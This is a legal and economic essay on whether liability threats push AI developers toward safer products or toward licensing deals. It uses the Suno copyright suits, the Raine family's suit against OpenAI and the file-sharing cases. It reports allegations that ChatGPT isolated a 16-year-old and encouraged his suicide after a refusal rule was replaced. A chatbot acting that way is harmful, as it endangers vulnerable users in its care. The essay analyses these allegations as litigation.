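# Liability threats to AI developers: do they lead to safer products or to licensing deals?

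## What legal threats do AI developers face, and how can they respond?

Liability is legal responsibility for a wrong or a harm, and in a civil court it usually leads to a payment, an order to change one's conduct, or both. Developers of generative AI (software that learns patterns from large amounts of existing text, images or sound and produces new material on request) face liability claims mainly from two groups. Copyright owners sue over the works that developers copied to train their models. People hurt by a product, or their families, sue over the injury, and state governments have begun to do the same. Copyright suits against online companies go back more than 25 years. Under that pressure some file-sharing services closed, while many of the surviving services and video platforms bought licences and installed automatic filters. Whether lawsuits now push AI developers towards safer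 products or licensing deals depends a good deal on which law the claimant can use.

Suno is a company whose service turns a short written request into a finished song. In UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the labels UMG, Capitol and Sony Music allege that Suno copied decades of popular recordings to train its models, and that it got them by bypassing YouTube's technical locks and ripping the audio. They ask for an injunction ordering Suno to stop and up to $150,000 for each recording, or else their actual losses and Suno's profits, plus up to $2,500 for each time Suno bypassed a lock. The labels do not object to AI music as such, but they say Suno should sign licences, as other AI companies have done.

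Matthew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. In Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, drew him away from his family over several months and encouraged his plans to die. They want damages for his suffering and their own loss, in amounts to be determined at trial, and punitive damages. They also want an injunction that would mostly require product features: age checks, parental consent and controls, refusals to discuss suicide methods that hold even when users try to bypass them, an automatic end to such conversations, and warnings about psychological dependence. The injunction would also require an independent monitor to audit OpenAI every quarter.

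In principle, Suno could satisfy the labels with a licensing contract alone, without changing its software. OpenAI could also settle with the Raines for money, but the settlement would cover only one death and wouldn't protect the company from claims over later ones.

### Copyright claims

Copyright gives the author of a work, or whoever has bought the rights, exclusive control over copying, adapting, performing and distributing it. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes directly. The labels accuse Suno of direct infringement because, they say, Suno itself made the copies.

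Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, such as copyright infringement by a user of one's service. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes its two forms, vicarious and contributory liability. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Many lower courts used to hold a company contributorily liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court narrowed this rule in *Cox v. Sony*, holding that the company must intend the infringement, and that a copyright owner can show intent only if the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it.

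The ruling matters for AI because a chatbot has many lawful uses. *AI and copyright*, an overview by the law firm Clifford Chance, rates a contributory claim against the maker of a general-purpose chatbot as difficult to prove. That leaves the developer's own copying during training as the main target, and most of the litigation does concern training. An output filter, which checks what a model produces and blocks or alters matches to a forbidden set, is a weak defense against a training claim because the developer made the copies before any user typed a request.

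The developer's chief answer is fair use, the US defence that allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. A judge weighs four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it transforms the original;
- the nature of the work, since creative works get more protection than technical ones;
- how much of the work the user took;
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

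By mid-2026, according to Clifford Chance, US trial judges had ruled three times on fair use in AI training. They rejected the defence for a non-generative legal research tool and accepted it for two families of language models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. However, the judge in the Claude case, William Alsup, refused to extend it to books from pirate libraries.

The judges in the Claude and Llama cases both sided with the developers on training but disagreed about the fourth factor. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write: the pupils may grow into competitors, and copyright does not protect authors from competition. Judge Chhabria, in the Llama case, rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce endless competing works in very little time. Chhabria thought that authors with evidence of such flooding might well win, but also held that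 authors are not entitled to a market in training licences. UMG Recordings and its fellow labels argue the opposite in the Suno case, claiming that Suno's copying threatens their future business of licensing recordings to AI companies. If fair use covers training, developers don't need permission and owners have little to sell. The court in the Suno case had still not decided the point at the end of October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), a notice from a site that tracks AI copyright cases.

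Statutory damages make that uncertainty expensive. The law sets these sums for each infringed work, and an owner can choose them instead of actual losses without having to prove any loss. The chapter of the US Copyright Act headed *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* sets the range at $750 to $30,000 a work. A court may go up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and down to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect it. Each work counts once, however many copies were made, so a developer that trains on everything it can find is highly exposed. In September 2026 the labels filed another suit against Suno over 60,202 more recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). If they won on every one, the minimum ordinary award would be about $45 million and the maximum about $9 billion. An award of $9 billion is very unlikely, but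 the possibility affects any negotiation.

An injunction can hurt a developer more than damages. Besides ordering an infringer to stop, a court can order the destruction of infringing copies and the equipment used to make them. Congress wrote that rule with printing plates and film negatives in mind. It might apply to a trained model if a court found that the model contains copies of the works, but the few existing rulings on that question conflict. Clifford Chance contrasts an English judge's finding that the image generator Stable Diffusion stored none of its training pictures with a Munich court's ruling that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics.

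Section 512, which Congress enacted in 1998 in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, gives online services a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets set conditions. A service that stores its users' files owes no damages for infringing files if it does not know of them, removes them promptly on notice, does not profit directly from infringement that it could control, and cuts off repeat infringers. It has no duty to search for infringement. Services need not meet these conditions, and one that ignores them is not automatically liable. The safe harbour covers material that users store or send, so it seems to offer developers little protection for copies they made for training.

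### Injury claims

An injured person has no fixed sum to claim and usually has to build a case from several legal theories. In negligence, the claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Product liability makes a company responsible for injuries caused by defects in its product. In its strict form, the claimant need not show carelessness, only that the design was defective or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. The Raines plead both negligence and product liability. Their lawyers call ChatGPT a "mass-market product and/or product-like software", hedging because it is unclear whether product liability law applies to a conversation. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes a suit in which the parents of another ChatGPT user bring nine claims, including that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged suicide through its design choices. Families have also sued Character.AI,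 a maker of role-playing chatbots, on similar grounds.

The hard part for the claimant is proving that the defect caused the harm, because a suicide can have many causes, including illness, family, school and chance. California law does not require the product to be the only cause, and the Raines argue that OpenAI's conduct was "a substantial factor". To show this, they point to a design decision. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI replaced a rule that made ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation in May 2024. They argue that the conversations would have stopped under the old rule. By contrast, a record label that elects statutory damages does not have to prove that it lost any sales.

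State attorneys general can avoid some of this difficulty. Consumer protection laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, so a state can challenge what a company told the public about its product without proving what caused any one death. These laws usually set a civil penalty for each violation, the closest equivalent in injury cases to copyright's sum per work. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company separately on one day in October 2026, using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages in their complaints.

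Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, has blocked many injury claims against older online services. It forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, which shields the service from most claims over what its users post. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists intellectual property among the law's exceptions, so the law does not block copyright claims. If a record label and an injured user sued a platform over the same video, Section 230 could block the user's injury claim but not the label's copyright claim.

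Section 230 may be a much lower barrier to claims over generative AI, because it covers only content from another person and a chatbot composes its own replies. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* applies this limit to such tools, but the courts have not settled the question. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes one federal trial court that kept the immunity in place for a platform that used AI to moderate posts but doubted it for a platform whose AI tools rewrote advertisements. Even where Section 230 does not apply, the claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or deception.

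| | Copyright claim | Injury claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | The owner of the work, often a company with a large catalogue | The injured user or the family; a state attorney general on the public's behalf |
| What the claimant must prove | Ownership and unlicensed copying; the developer then has to establish fair use | Lack of care, a defect or a missing warning, and that it was a substantial factor in the harm; for a state, an unfair or deceptive practice |
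| How the court sets damages | Actual losses and the infringer's profits, or $750 to $150,000 a work with no proof of loss | From evidence of loss and suffering at trial, sometimes with punitive damages; for a state, usually a penalty per violation |
| Can the claimant sell permission in advance? | Yes, for a whole catalogue in one contract | In practice no: nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, and courts generally refuse to let consumers sign away claims for injury by a defective product |

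### Five ways to respond

A threatened company can fight, as Suno is doing, and need not change anything in the meantime. It also has five other options, which it can combine. Only some of them lead to a safer product, meaning one its maker has changed so that it harms people less often or less badly, whether or not those people have sued.

The company can change the product itself by retraining a model on different material, dropping a feature, checking users' ages or rewriting the instructions that govern a chatbot's replies. Such a change makes the product safer if it reduces harm to people in general as well as to the claimant. It does not always end the legal threat. For example, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the labels' latest suit concerns Suno's newer v6 models, which they believe Suno trained indirectly on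 unlicensed music.

A developer can leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. Many commercial AI tools already do this for the riskiest copyright cases, such as pictures of famous cartoon characters. Whether a filter makes a product safer depends on what the company blocks. A filter that stops a chatbot from coaching a suicidal teenager clearly makes it safer, but one that blocks only the works of owners who have sued or signed a deal protects only those owners. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the Raines allege OpenAI had the technology to halt dangerous conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material.

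A threatened company can strike a licensing bargain, in which it pays a rights holder for permission and the rights holder often drops a suit in return. This does not by itself make the product safer, because the model can keep producing the same output, with the same effects on everyone outside the contract. Some licences do require the company to add controls, and those should be judged on their own merits. Developers can also wait to buy a licence until someone sues. The record labels quote an early Suno investor who doubted that backing the company would have been wise if it had started with label deals, because it needed to build the product "without the constraints".

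A developer can pay claims as they arise and continue as before. In its 2024 paper on Section 230, the Congressional Research Service expects some online services to do roughly this if Congress exposes them to more lawsuits. They may continue the risky activity where they think suits are unlikely or the business is worth the cost. Payment compensates the people who win their claims but leaves the product as dangerous as it was.

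A developer can also shut down a service. This ends the harm from that service but doesn't produce a safer product, and users may move to a rival that is no better. Withdrawing only part of a service, for example from users under 18, is a change to the product and can make it safer if the age check works.

A company's choice among these responses depends largely on how much each one costs and whom the company has to pay. Suno can choose any of the five, but OpenAI has only four in the Raines' lawsuit because no one can sell it a licence.

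## When does a threat of liability buy safety, and when does it buy permission?

From 1960 to the mid-1980s, lawyers and economists worked out most of the theory behind the choice between making a product safer and buying permission, using cattle, taxis and power stations as examples. In this theory, a company threatened with liability compares its expected losses in court, the cost of changing its product and, if anyone can sell it permission, the price of that permission. It then chooses the cheapest option.

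### Paying for harm or preventing it

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy the crops. Three steers destroy $6 worth a year and four destroy $10 worth, while a fence would cost $9 a year. A cattle-raiser who is liable for the damage will put up the fence for a herd of four, but will leave the land open and pay for the crops if the herd is three. Liability leads to prevention only where prevention costs less than paying for the damage.

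*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) summarises Calabresi's theory of accident law, which aims to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. The law should therefore usually put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For a chatbot, that is probably the developer, who can change the model's behaviour for every user at once, while a parent can supervise only their own children.

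The form of liability also matters. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) finds that a company has reason to take proper care both under negligence and under strict liability, where it pays however careful it was, but that negligence does nothing to limit how much of a risky activity goes on. Under negligence, taxi drivers who always drive carefully owe nothing for the pedestrians they still hit, so fares stay too low and people take too many taxi rides. A chatbot maker that met the legal standard of care would likewise owe nothing for the harm its product still caused, however many users it signed up.

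### Buying permission

Coase's better-known point is that the neighbours can also strike a deal. Suppose the farmer makes a profit of $2 from a piece of land and the cattle destroy $3 worth of its crop. The cattle-raiser would otherwise owe $3, so both gain if the cattle-raiser pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land unplanted. The farmer has then sold permission for the cattle to keep wandering across the land, and nobody has built a fence.

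Coase then argued that the herd would end up the same size even if the cattle-raiser owed nothing, because the farmer would offer money for a smaller herd. The law would only settle who pays whom. This holds if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase himself called "very unrealistic". In practice people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) describes the costless bargain as little more than a convenient fiction for Coase, who never intended to offer a theorem. For AI, these costs are modest when a record label and a developer negotiate, but close to prohibitive between a developer and the people its chatbot may hurt next year.

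Calabresi and Melamed sort legal rights by how the law protects them. Under a property rule, an outsider must buy the right at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, the outsider can take or destroy the right and then pay a price the state sets. The law can also forbid selling the right. A copyright owner has some protection of the first two kinds, since an injunction works as a property rule and damages work as a liability rule.

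The law protects people against accidents almost entirely through liability rules because property rights would be impractical. If everyone had a property right not to be hit by a car, drivers would have to negotiate beforehand with everyone they might hit, which would cost so much that it would rule out many worthwhile activities.

### A copyright claim in numbers

Most legal disputes end in a bargain, but the likely result in court still shapes the terms. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, studied divorce, where probably fewer than one couple in ten took a contested issue to a judge. They describe what each spouse would get at trial as "bargaining chips". Neither will accept a deal that leaves them worse off than a trial would.

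The same reasoning applies to the price of a copyright licence. In an invented example, a developer earns $30 million from using a catalogue of recordings in a way that may be fair use, and the owner loses $8 million in sales as a result. If the owner sues, it has an even chance of winning $40 million, and each side spends $5 million on the case.

The owner expects 0.5 × 40 = 20 from the suit, less 5 in legal costs, so it will accept any fee above 15. The developer expects to pay the same 20 plus its own 5, so it will agree to any fee below 25. Any fee between 15 and 25 suits both. The range is 10 wide because settling saves each side 5 in legal costs. The owner's true loss of 8 doesn't affect the range, because the owner suffers it whether the two sides settle or fight.

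The developer could also install a filter that costs 10 and ends the use.

| | Developer | Owner | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight the suit | 30 − 25 = 5 | 15 − 8 = 7 | 12 |
| Licence at a fee of 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 22 |
| Filter that ends the use | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The developer would rather fight a lawsuit than install a filter. The owner also prefers a lawsuit to ending the use, because the expected award is well above the harm. Filtering would be better for the two combined only if the owner's loss were more than 40, which is the developer's earnings plus the cost of the filter. An owner who expects AI songs to replace its catalogue might well face a loss that large and want the use to stop.

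A licence can include a narrower filter. If the filter cost the developer 1 to run and 2 in lost earnings, and saved the owner 5, the two would gain a combined 2 by adding it to the contract. It would cover only that owner's recordings, since no one else is paying for it.

A likely injunction raises the license fee. Suppose that a win for the owner in court would also stop a third of the use, costing the developer another 10. An even chance of losing 10 is worth 5, so the most the developer will pay rises from 25 to 30. The owner's minimum rises only from 15 to about 16.3, because the owner gains just an even chance of avoiding a third of its loss of 8. The midpoint of the range rises from 20 to about 23. An injunction can therefore be worth a lot to an owner who doesn't want to stop the use.

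The fee does not compensate third parties. Suppose the same use costs 40 to people outside the deal, such as session musicians who own no rights in the recordings and lose work to generated songs. Counting everyone, the licence is now worth 22 − 40 = −18 and the filter −10, so the filter would be better overall. The developer and the owner still sign the licence for the same fee, because neither of them bears any of the 40. The musicians' continuing loss is residual harm, meaning harm that remains once a deal is in place and falls on someone outside it.

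Calabresi and Melamed use the example of a landowner who sells to a polluter. The neighbours might be willing to pay the landowner not to sell, but there are too many of them to organise a payment. Calabresi and Melamed argue that in such cases it can be most efficient for the state to tax or forbid the sale.

### An injury claim in numbers

A developer can't buy the right to injure its future users, so if it keeps its chatbot running, it has to choose between taking care and paying claims. Suppose a chatbot's expected harm to its users is 40 over a year, and it has so many users that the actual total will be close to that. The developer can spend 10 on care, for instance on recognising users in crisis, and cut the harm to 10. Society gains from this, since spending 10 prevents harm of 30.

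Whether it is worth doing for the developer depends on q, the chance that victims recover their losses. Assume strict liability and, to keep things simple, a single ruling that decides all the claims. Without care the developer expects to pay 40q. With care it spends 10 and expects to pay another 10q. Care is cheaper when

10 + 10q < 40q, which means 10 < 30q, or q > 1/3.

If q is one quarter, the developer pays 10 on average without care and 12.5 with it, so it will keep paying claims and leave the product unchanged.

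Under negligence, a developer that takes proper care owes nothing, so it compares 10 with 40q and the threshold for q falls to one quarter. The difference is small, and neither rule induces proper care when q is low.

Several things can make q low. Victims may not connect the harm with the product, or may be unable to prove the connection. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) finds that many companies selling automated legal advice disclaim liability in their terms of service, that proving fault in an opaque system takes costly expertise, and that people who turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer are badly placed to sue over it.

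The parties' experience in court may lower q further. Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguishes repeat players, who litigate often and have little at stake in any one case, from one-shotters, who rarely go to court and may have a great deal at stake. An AI developer is a repeat player and a bereaved family is a one-shotter. The developer can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight those likely to produce a favorable ruling, while the family has little reason to refuse a settlement to help later claimants. Over time, the published rulings would favor the developer. But a record label is also a repeat player, and it cares as much as the developer about the next fair use ruling.

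*A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary on Galanter's essay, disputes this, holding that nobody had yet shown repeat play to be important in litigation. The effect on q is therefore only a reasonable guess. Lawyers who bring many similar cases can also make up for their clients' inexperience, and the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 used the same outside lawyers.

### Developers that cannot pay

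A judgment-proof company has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. In Shavell's model, a party with assets below a certain level takes no care under strict liability.

Give the developer in the injury example assets of 12. Without care it can lose at most 12, so it expects to pay 12q. If it spends 10 on care, only 2 is left for victims to collect, and it expects to pay 10 + 2q in all. Care is cheaper when

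10 + 2q < 12q, which means 10 < 10q, or q > 1.

This developer never gains from taking care. Even if victims were certain to win, it would only break even.

| Developer's assets | Expected cost without care | Expected cost with care | Care pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 40q | 10 + 10q | q is above 1/3 |
| 30 | 30q | 10 + 10q | q is above 1/2 |
| 12 | 12q | 10 + 2q | never |

Negligence again does somewhat better. The developer with 12 would compare 10 with 12q and take care if q were above five sixths.

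Rare disasters make the problem much worse. A 1% chance of harm worth 4,000 also has an expected value of 40. Suppose spending 10 cuts the chance to a quarter of 1%. Under strict liability, even if victims were certain to recover whatever the developer had left, that spending would pay off only for a developer with assets of more than 1,330. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Even a very rich AI developer can be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough.

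Insurance may not solve this. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims, so they may be reluctant to buy it. Compulsory insurance, a common reform proposal, overcomes that reluctance, but Shavell warns that it can lead a company to take less care if the insurer cannot see how careful the company is.

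A company that cannot pay is a different problem from a company that nobody sues. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, notes that earlier writers often treated the two as one. In the example, a company that escapes suits has a low q, and better access to courts would help. But raising q to 1 changes nothing for the company with assets of 12.

### When a licence is likely

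A developer can license a right only if the holder can sell it and the developer knows who the holder is before the harm occurs. It can therefore license a record label's catalogue, but it cannot buy permission in advance from the users its product will injure next year, because it does not know who they are and they cannot sell the right not to be injured.

A threat is also more credible if there are few claimants or they act together. If the claim of 40 is split among 100 owners, each has an even chance of winning 0.4, which is worth 0.2. No one will spend 5 on a suit for that, so the developer can ignore them all. Galanter mentions the lone holder of performing rights as someone whose claim is too small to be worth enforcing. An organisation that licenses many songwriters' work together can turn such claims into a credible threat.

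Injunctions can create the opposite difficulty if each of many owners can block the whole product. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that would pay $10 million for a park on land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values their plot at $8,000. The sale would benefit everyone, but if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, hoping for a share of the surplus, the total price exceeds $10 million and the town gets no park. A developer that needed permission from every author on the internet would face much the same problem.

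Damages have to be large enough to make the threat credible. If the court in the example awarded only the true loss of 8, the owner would spend 5 to win an expected 4, so it wouldn't sue and the developer would have no reason to pay. Statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss, do much to remove this obstacle.

The two sides also need to roughly agree on the likely result. If the owner puts its chance of winning at 90% and the developer puts it at 10%, the owner will want at least 31 and the developer will offer at most 9. With these figures, a deal is possible only if their estimates are no more than 25 percentage points apart. Uncertainty that both sides share is much less of an obstacle, and it can even help, because a developer that fears a huge award will pay extra to avoid the risk.

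Finally, a licensing deal requires enough revenue to share. If the use earned only 5 and the developer could drop it at no cost, no fee could cover the owner's loss of 8 and still leave the developer a profit. Closing the service, or that part of it, would then be the sensible result.

These conditions don't exactly separate copyright claims from injury claims. A famous actor's rights over their voice meet most of them, so a dispute over an imitation could well end in a licence. An unknown photographer has a copyright but may have no realistic way to make a developer pay.

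### Objections

Companies also respond to bad publicity, and a developer might fear a scandal more than a damages award. Shavell's 1980 paper illustrates this with restaurants. If diners know how likely each restaurant is to poison them, restaurants will take proper care even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, a careful restaurant can't charge more than a careless one, so restaurants stay careless.

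News reports that link a death to a named chatbot do give the public some of this knowledge, and reporters often learn of these deaths through lawsuits. Reputation is probably much less effective at preventing slow harms, such as growing dependence, that are hard to trace to one product. It also does little to protect people who are not customers.

Regulation can require a safety measure without any victim having to sue. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that regulators know too little about the risks, while liability deters less when victims don't sue or companies can't pay. Using the two together is generally better than relying on one. This makes the later evidence harder to interpret, because a change that follows a lawsuit may be due more to a new law or a scandal at about the same time.

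A more direct objection is that settlements can include safety terms. Mnookin and Kornhauser describe some divorcing parents who trade money for time with their children and others who give up money for the children's sake. A bereaved family may likewise care more about changing the product than about the payment. When q is one quarter, care costs the developer 10 and saves it 7.5 in later claims, so the family could get the change by accepting 2.5 less. As q approaches zero, the family would have to give up nearly 10.

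Someone also has to check for years afterwards that the developer is keeping its word. Coase counted such inspection among the costs of any bargain, and a family is poorly equipped to do it. The Raines have asked for an independent monitor, who would deal with this problem if they get one.

A licence fee can also fund systems that detect copying, and the contract can require the developer to run them. But an owner has reason to pay for monitoring only up to the value of the losses it prevents for that owner. In the example, the owner would spend up to 8 to prevent its own loss and nothing to prevent the session musicians' loss of 40. If the fee depends on the number of songs generated, the owner also gains as the service grows.

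### Predictions

If this account is right, the record of lawsuits against file-sharing services, video platforms and AI developers should show certain patterns.

- Suits by large catalogue owners should mostly end in licences if the defendant has revenue, and in closure if it has little. The theory would be in trouble if rich defendants regularly dropped the disputed use instead of paying.
- Licence fees should follow the legal threat, rising when an injunction becomes more likely and falling when courts accept fair use. If developers went on paying similar fees after clear wins in court, they would have to be buying something other than protection from suits, such as better data.
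- Copyright filters should mainly protect owners who can sue or bargain for them. Equally good protection for small, unorganised creators would count against the theory.
- Injury suits should change products at well-funded developers once victims have a real prospect of winning, and the changes should reach users in general, since nobody knows who the next victim will be. Developers with few assets should carry on much as before until they close. If rich developers facing strong claims kept settling and changed nothing, the prediction would be wrong. If they made big changes while victims had almost no chance in court, reputation or regulation would be the better explanation.
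- People who have neither a catalogue to license nor a claim worth bringing should be about as badly off after a licence as before it.

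## What did the lawsuits against file-sharing services achieve?

File-sharing programs let people copy music and films from one another's computers over the internet. Starting in 1999, record labels and film studios sued the companies that offered these programs, and in the US the copyright owners eventually won every major case. Nearly all the companies closed, and few ever obtained a licence. The software that replaced their programs was harder to police.

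### The Betamax rule

The file-sharing companies relied on *Sony v. Universal*, a 1984 Supreme Court ruling about a home video recorder. Universal and Disney had sued Sony because buyers of its Betamax machine could tape copyrighted programmes. The Court decided by five votes to four that Sony was not liable. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court borrowed the patent-law principle that the seller of an ordinary article of commerce is not responsible for buyers who misuse it. The Betamax qualified because it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as taping a broadcast to watch it later.

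Sony therefore had no legal reason to change its video recorder, although an appeals court later pointed out that removing the fast-forward button would have cut infringement sharply. Unlike an online service, Sony had no further contact with buyers after the sale and no way of knowing what they taped.

### Napster's index

Shawn Fanning created Napster in 1999. Songs stayed on users' computers and travelled directly between them, but Napster's servers kept a central index of who was online and which songs they had, and every search went through it.

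*Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities* (Giblin, 2012) traces how Napster's index made it liable. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that Napster was probably contributorily liable because it knew about specific infringing files and provided the "site and facilities" for sharing them. The Betamax rule bars courts from presuming knowledge merely because a system could be misused, but it did not protect an operator that learned of particular infringing files and left them up. Napster was probably vicariously liable too, because free music attracted the users on whom its future income depended, and the company could search the index and bar infringers.

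The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, then ordered Napster to block the songs that the labels identified. Napster first blocked file names, but users got round this by misspelling titles. It then moved to fingerprinting, which identifies a recording by comparing a numerical summary of it with a database, and told the court that it could block 99.4% of the songs on the list. Patel insisted on all of them. Napster had switched off its servers on 1 July 2001, and the free service never came back. An order to filter might have kept Napster running with less infringement, but Napster could block every listed song only by closing.

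In February 2001 Napster offered the record companies $1 billion over five years for licenses to their music, and they refused. The media group Bertelsmann, which owned one of the major labels, lent Napster money to build a paid, licensed version. Napster also agreed to pay songwriters and music publishers $26 million, but it never secured licenses for the recordings it needed. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2002, and a judge blocked its sale to Bertelsmann. Roxio, a software company, bought the Napster name for about $5 million and opened a licensed music service under it in October 2003.

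The refusal fits bargaining theory, because Napster had almost no earnings to share. The labels were also making more money than ever from CDs. In *What's Past Is Prologue* (2025), a panel discussion published by Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, former Warner Music executive Howie Singer argues that successful companies are slow to make deals over new technology, and that the labels are more willing to license AI now because streaming growth is slowing.

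### Getting rid of the index

Napster's rivals wanted to offer the same free music without the features that had made it liable.

Aimster, created by John Deep, largely copied Napster but encrypted everything its users sent to one another. Deep argued that he could not know what they were sharing and that Aimster was therefore more like a video recorder than like Napster.

Gnutella had no central index, and users' computers passed search requests to one another. Two programmers at a company owned by AOL wrote the program in two weeks. AOL quickly withdrew it, but thousands of people already had it and other programmers soon released their own versions. Nobody could shut the network down, but it worked badly because every search added to the load on every user's computer, and at one point it collapsed for more than a month.

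FastTrack, the system behind Kazaa, was a compromise. It used the computers of people with the fastest connections to do the work that Napster's servers had done, usually without their owners realising. Kazaa's makers licensed the system to two other companies, which offered it as Grokster and Morpheus. People downloaded Kazaa alone about 317 million times in less than four years. In *When Code Isn't Law*, Wu (2003) compared programmers of this kind to tax lawyers looking for a gap between a law's aims and its wording.

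Giblin argues that the Napster ruling showed file-sharing developers how to avoid liability. But by Giblin's own dates, Gnutella and Kazaa appeared in 2000, before the appeals court ruled. Their designers were probably responding to the lawsuit and the older law it relied on, and the ruling later confirmed that they had guessed correctly.

Put in numbers, the incentive is stark. Suppose a service's users cause copyright owners $40 million of harm a year. A filter would cost the company 10 and cut the harm to 10. Removing the index would make searches slower, which costs the company 5, and leave the harm at 40, but it would end the company's liability. If q is the chance that owners recover their losses, the company expects to pay:

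- 40q if it changes nothing;
- 10 + 10q if it installs the filter;
- 5 if it removes the index.

For the company, removing the index is always cheaper than filtering, and it is cheaper than doing nothing once q is above one eighth. A stronger threat of liability therefore makes the company more likely to blind itself by removing the index. But when the owners' losses are included, removing the index costs 45 and filtering costs 20.

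Courts disagreed about what to do. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, ruled against Aimster in 2003. It treated Aimster's encryption as wilful blindness, a deliberate effort not to learn what one strongly suspects. It also held that a service with lawful uses must show that reducing the infringement would have been disproportionately costly. In the example, this test would favour the filter. Critics of the test objected that it could have forced Sony to remove the fast-forward button from the Betamax.

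The Ninth Circuit ruled for Grokster and Morpheus in 2004. Although about 90% of the use was infringing, the rest amounted to hundreds of thousands of lawful exchanges, so the Betamax rule applied. The companies could be liable only if they knew of specific infringements when they could act on them, and they had designed their programs so that this never happened. The court also considered it irrelevant that they could have changed the software through updates.

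### Liability for intent

In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Grokster decision. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, but it did not settle how much control a developer must keep. It found three signs that the companies intended to promote infringement: they had courted Napster's former users, had made no attempt to filter, and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The failure to filter would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

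A developer who wrote the same program but kept quiet about piracy might therefore have escaped liability. Wu thought the companies lost because they were so brazen, and contrasted them with Apple, which behaved respectably even though its iTunes store arguably threatened the labels more.

Grokster settled and closed within months. StreamCast, the company behind Morpheus, kept litigating and lost in 2006. LimeWire, which made a popular Gnutella program, lasted longest. A court found it liable in 2010 and ordered it to stop distributing its software that October.

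| Product | Result in court | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Betamax | Sony won in 1984 | Stayed on sale without a redesign |
| Napster | Order to block songs, 2001 | Bankrupt in 2002; a new owner used the name for a licensed service |
| Aimster | Order to stop, upheld in 2003 | Closed |
| Grokster | Won twice, then lost in 2005 | Settled and closed |
| Morpheus | Lost in 2006 | Its company became insolvent |
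| Kazaa | Lost in Australia in 2005 | Settled in 2006 for more than $100 million |
| BearShare | Settled in 2006 for $30 million | Sold to iMesh, a former defendant that had obtained licences |
| LimeWire | Lost in 2010 | Closed, then settled for $105 million |

This record only partly matches the prediction that defendants with revenue end up with licences. iMesh got licences, but LimeWire had to close even though it sold a paid version of its program. The defendants without much money closed, as expected. When a service closed, its users could usually download a free replacement.

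### Programs with no company behind them

Giblin found that the number of file-sharing programs grew after the Grokster ruling. SourceForge, which hosts software projects, listed 2,180 of them under file sharing in October 2007 and 3,502 in December 2008. By one estimate, more than nine million people were sharing files at any given moment in 2007.

These figures show that the legal victories did not stop file sharing, but they are weak evidence for Giblin's stronger claim that the ruling led to the growth. Both counts date from after the ruling, so there is no earlier level to compare them with. A listed project may also have had few users or none.

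Giblin's explanation for the failure is more convincing. Copyright holders had long enforced their rights by suing the few businesses that could copy on a large scale, which worked because a printing press or a recorder factory costs money and its owner wants a profit. People can write file-sharing software without a large investment or any prospect of profit. In 2004 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote a working file-sharing program in 15 lines of code, and someone soon wrote one in six. Many developers worked for free and published their code, so others could carry on if they stopped. A plaintiff can also collect little from a hobbyist with few assets.

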